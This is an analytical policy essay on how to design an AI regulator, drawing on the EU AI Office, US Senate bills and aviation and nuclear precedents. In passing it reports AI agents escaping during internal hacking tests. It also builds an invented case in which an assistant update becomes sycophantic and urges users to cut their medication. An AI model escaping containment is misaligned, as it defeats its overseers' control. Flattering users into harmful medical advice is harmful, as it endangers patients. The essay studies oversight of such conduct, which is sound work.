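Two Senate bills of 2023 would have created similar bodies for online platforms, but both lapsed when that Congress ended. The *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023*, from Democrats Michael Bennet and Peter Welch, covered services that mostly offer content generated by algorithms, which probably included chatbots. Its five-member commission would have had a research office of at least 20 people and a duty to help any federal agency that asked. Ryan Calo wanted that kind of help from a commission without rule-making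 power, but this one could also have made rules, heard complaints from anyone and fined a platform up to 15 percent of its annual worldwide revenue.

A single body with every power can still be slow. Under the Bennet–Welch bill, an 18-member council would have drafted codes of conduct, with six seats for platforms, six for public-interest groups and academics, and six for technical experts. The council could not have voted on a draft until 180 days after work began, and the public would then have had at least 45 days to comment, so the commission could have adopted a code after 225 days at the earliest. The commission could also have written a rule without the council, but only through ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking.

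The other bill, the *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023*, came from Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican. According to Graham's office, it would have required the largest platforms to hold a licence, which they could lose for repeatedly breaking the law. The commission would have shared enforcement with the FTC and the Justice Department. Techdirt's *Senators Warren & Graham Want To Create New Online Speech Police Commission* objected that the FTC already did most of this work, and that giving all three bodies more power would lead to clashes. The same could happen in AI if the older agencies kept the job given to a new commission.

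In June 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for an AI body like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). That comparison suggests licensing, since commercial reactors need the NRC's permission to operate. A month later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulator. According to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing a plan of the same type.

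### The European AI Office

The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, already combines most of these functions. On 2 August 2026 it began enforcing the European Union's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers, each stronger than the last:

1. The Office can demand documents from a developer.
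2. If the documents are not enough, or if its scientific panel warns of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code.
3. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Fines can reach 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can also make a developer's promises binding and close the matter, which may fix the problem sooner than a long dispute would.

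The Office takes confidential complaints from the public and reports from whistleblowers, and promises to keep both confidential, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It has no public database like SaferProducts.gov, but the Act requires chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with AI.

Its first formal step was to question companies. By 1 September the Commission had written to more than 30, mostly about safety and copyright, according to an AFP report in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The Office also sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). An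 advisory commission without subpoena power could not have made such formal requests.

On 6 December, more than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during internal tests. The Office's supporters can fairly say that its powers were new, but the delay suggests that a clear legal mandate over internal testing matters at least as much as putting every power in one body.

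### What one body gains

The best argument for a single body is that few people understand frontier models well enough to regulate them. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, the European Commission's AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If the United States had separate bodies to test models, investigate incidents and enforce rules, they would compete for the same engineers. In a single body, the engineer who found a fault could also tell the lawyers what a reasonable repair would involve.

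A single body that received all the reports would also notice patterns. If three developers each tell a different agency that an AI agent has escaped through the same piece of software, each agency sees an isolated mistake.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is a precedent for combining functions in one agency. It opened in 2011 with consumer-protection work that Congress had transferred from seven agencies, several of which had focused more on bank solvency than on protecting consumers. The bureau takes complaints, examines companies, writes rules and files lawsuits. Its staff use the complaints to help decide which companies to examine.

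The bureau also shows the risk of consolidation. In February 2025 its acting head, Russell Vought, told staff to stop examinations, investigations and rule-making, so one appointee halted work that seven agencies had once shared. Since *Slaughter*, Congress can do little to stop a President from installing someone who would do the same at an AI commission.

### Why some functions conflict

People confide less in an official who can punish them. Suppose an engineer accidentally leaves a monitoring system off for a weekend while a powerful model is running, and nothing goes wrong. Other developers could learn from her mistake. But if she reports it to a body that can fine her employer $1 million a day, the company's lawyers will want a say in her report, and she may decide not to file one.

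A body that promotes an industry may judge its products leniently. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists both helping businesses adopt AI and investigating developers among the Office's tasks. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would put its new under secretary in the Commerce Department, which promotes American technology abroad.

These two problems call for dividing the work in different ways. To keep reports confidential, Congress would separate the people who collect them from the people who impose fines. To prevent lenient judgements, it would separate promoting the industry from regulating it. Neither problem is a reason to put the test laboratory and the enforcement lawyers in different agencies. Congress has tried both kinds of separation in other industries.

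### The Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. By the early 1970s critics, including scientists at its own laboratories, were accusing it of playing down doubts about emergency cooling systems. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation in January 1975, and a separate agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and development.

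The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had a clearer mission but largely the same staff and rules. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny concluded that the old philosophy of promoting nuclear power still influenced some of the NRC's work. The biggest changes in practice came after the accident, when the NRC tightened its rules and stationed more inspectors at plants, and the industry founded its own institute to review plants confidentially.

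A President can also partly undo a split between promotion and regulation. According to the AI Now Institute, executive orders in 2025 gave the White House budget office oversight of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule-making. They also required the commission to shorten its licensing reviews and to consult the Departments of Defense and Energy about radiation limits. The Department of Energy inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's role of promoting nuclear power, so the orders restored some of the promoter's influence over regulation.

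### Accident investigators and the aviation regulator

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation. The department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which the board often had to criticise. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Ontario, and the crew managed to land. The board recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor, but the FAA let the manufacturer modify the doors voluntarily. In March 1974 the same kind of failure brought down another DC-10 near Paris, killing all 346 people on board. Congress removed the board from the department the following year.

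Once independent, the board could criticise the FAA without going through a shared boss, but it still could not make the FAA act. After a fire in an airliner's cargo hold in 1988, the board urged the FAA to require fire detection and extinguishing systems in holds of that type. The FAA declined, largely because of the cost. In May 1996 a fire in such a hold brought down a ValuJet airliner in Florida, killing 110 people. The FAA required the systems in 1998.

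The ValuJet crash also drew attention to the FAA's conflict of interest, since its statute required it to promote aviation as well as keep it safe. Congress removed the duty to promote in October 1996. But the legislators who negotiated the final text said they intended only to address a public perception of conflict, not to change the FAA's organisation or functions.

American airlines became much safer over the next decade. The change of wording probably contributed little, because airlines, unions and the FAA were also starting to analyse safety data together, and cockpit warning systems were improving. The FAA stayed close to the industry, and let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019. Deleting a word from a statute does little to change a regulator that relies on the manufacturer's engineers. An AI regulator with too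 few engineers of its own would similarly end up relying on those of the companies it regulates.

### Confidential reports to NASA

Separating the body that collects reports of mistakes from the body that punishes them has a better record. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

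The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to punish most people who used it. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the programme to NASA, which has no power over pilots.

1. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of a mistake or hazard.
2. NASA's analysts may call back with questions, and then remove everything that identifies the person.
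3. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA and others who can fix it. The rest goes into a public database for researchers.
4. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it normally waives the penalty for anyone who reported within 10 days, provided that the violation was unintentional.

Accidents and crimes get no such protection. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

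The FAA's experience suggests that a promise of leniency works better when someone other than the regulator holds the evidence, but it doesn't rule out letting a regulator receive admissions of mistakes. Since the late 1990s, many airlines have run programmes in which an FAA official helps to review employees' reports, under agreements that rule out punishment for most honest mistakes. Those agreements give employees some of the protection that NASA's independence provides.

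Copying the aviation reporting system for AI would be harder because there are so few developers. Thousands of people could have reported that "a captain on a night approach misread the altitude", but a report that 1,200 agents escaped from a hacking test would identify the developer at once, even with every name removed. An AI version could still protect the individual engineer and hold back details until several companies had reported something similar. Congress would also have to decide how far to protect the company. Forgiving a pilot's honest mistake does the public little harm, but forgiving a developer that skipped a safeguard to save money would give developers less reason to install safeguards.

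### The nuclear objection

Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, opened a U.S. House hearing on nuclear power by calling the NRC a "slow-moving bureaucratic mess" that had held the industry back for decades. Anyone who agrees with him has reason to worry about Khanna's proposal. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered in the five years after 1973. More recently, NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it had spent over $500 million preparing its application for NRC approval. An AI developer facing a comparable process might release a model two years late or move abroad. Lyons (2026) similarly argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that compulsory vetting would do little for security while harming innovation and competition.

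The reply is that reactors had other problems. Growth in electricity demand slowed after the 1973 oil shock, and high interest rates made long construction projects very expensive. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) studied five decades of American construction data and attributed more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising labour. They found that safety rules explained only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings.

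Events after 2000 support the reply. The NRC expected so many applications that it built a third office building, which it never filled, according to the Washington Examiner's *The man leading Trump's nuclear renaissance* (2026). The NRC later licensed 14 large reactors. Utilities finished two of them, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, years late and at more than twice the original budget. Companies had permission to build the other 12 but chose not to or gave up.

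The NRC still bears some responsibility, because its rules also affect what a licensed design costs to build. But the complaint is about having to get permission, and a combined AI body need not have the power to license. A commission that tests models, publishes complaints and orders repairs delays nobody until it finds a fault. The nuclear objection therefore counts heavily against licensing, which Sunstein left open, and much less against the rest of his list. The International Center for Law & Economics recommends expiry dates and compulsory reviews for the rules themselves. Reviews are an easy way to guard against outdated rules. Expiry dates are riskier, since a divided Congress could let a good rule lapse by failing to agree.

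### Strengthening the agencies that exist

The alternative is to create no new body. In September 2026 the members of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed principles that advise against new AI-specific regulators and favour applying each sector's existing rules, according to Forkast. An existing agency already knows its field and doesn't have to wait for the Senate to confirm five commissioners. Congress could also add expertise to an existing agency. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Platform Commission Act Introduced in U.S. Senate* mentions a House bill that would have put a digital bureau inside the FTC.

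Senator Michael Bennet's office (2024) answers that the FTC and the Justice Department lack expert staff, must watch the whole economy and have tended to react to harms after the fact. The staffing argument is weak, since Congress could pay for 100 engineers at the FTC as easily as at a new commission. The breadth of the agencies' work is a better argument, because an agency that also handles mergers, funeral homes and fake reviews will move people off AI whenever something else is more pressing.

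Extra money also wouldn't give existing agencies clear authority over work inside a developer's laboratory. Congress could grant one of them that authority, but the agency would then need most of the staff, tests and powers of a new commission.

### One faulty update and five kinds of body

An invented case shows how the designs differ in practice. An update to a popular assistant makes it more likely to agree with users. When users complain about a drug's side effects, it now urges some of them to cut the dose or stop taking the drug. Each week 200,000 users make such complaints, and the assistant gives this advice to 1 in 20 of them, or 10,000 people. One in 10 of those people follows it, and 1 in 50 of those who do ends up in hospital, which adds up to 20 admissions a week until somebody fixes the fault.

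Assume that the first news story appears in week 8 and that the developer has not reported the problem to anyone.

| Body | What it learns | When | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | What journalists and witnesses say | Week 8, with a hearing months later | Recommend that developers test updates on medical questions |
| Testing only | How often each version gives the bad advice | Week 1 if its tests cover medication, otherwise week 8 | Tell the developer, and publish if its access agreement allows |
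| Information only | Complaints from patients, doctors and pharmacists | Week 3 | Publish the complaints and warn users |
| Enforcement only | The news story, then the developer's records | Week 8, with the records in week 10 | Order the developer to restore the old version, and fine it |
| Combined | Complaints, then its own test results and the developer's records | Week 3, with test results a few days later | Warn users and order the old version back in week 4 |

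The body that handles complaints learns of the problem early because even a few complaints stand out when a product previously had almost none. If 1 in 10 hospital cases leads to a complaint, it receives about two a week, or six by the end of week 3. It cannot tell from six complaints whether the update was responsible. The laboratory could find out in an afternoon. In 200 test conversations about side effects, the new version would give the bad advice about 10 times, while the old one might not give it at all. But a laboratory that concentrates on hacking and biological weapons, as CAISI does, would have no reason to run that test until somebody told it about the complaints.

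If the combined body gets the old version restored at the end of week 4, about 80 people will have gone to hospital. If the enforcement body acts alone and issues an order at the end of week 10, about 200 will have. The information body could warn the public in week 4, and the bad publicity might persuade the developer to restore the old version just as quickly. If the developer didn't, users who missed the warning would stay at risk.

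Most of the combined body's advantage comes from passing information along quickly, which separate agencies can also do if the law requires it. Suppose the complaints office had to send any cluster of complaints to the laboratory within a day, and the laboratory had to send its results to the enforcement agency. If this took a week longer than in a combined body, about 20 more people would go to hospital, but that is much less harm than if each agency had to find out about the problem for itself. A combined body could also be slow if it were badly run, because its complaints staff and engineers might not talk to each other.

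The House bills would not help much here. The FRONTIER Act probably would not apply, because the harm is spread over many separate incidents, and the AI Kill Switch Act might not apply until 10 people had died. An AI commission with authority only over catastrophic risk would have to leave the case to the FTC, or to the FDA if the assistant counted as a medical device.

Suppose an engineer at the developer notices in week 1 that the new version has become oddly agreeable about medication. If she reports it at once and the company restores the old version by the end of that week, about 20 people go to hospital instead of 80. She is more likely to speak to someone who cannot fine her employer. A NASA-style office could take her report, but it could not just add it to a database for later study, as NASA does with most of its reports, because people would be hurt in the meantime. It would have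 to report the fault to the laboratory the same day and withhold only her name.
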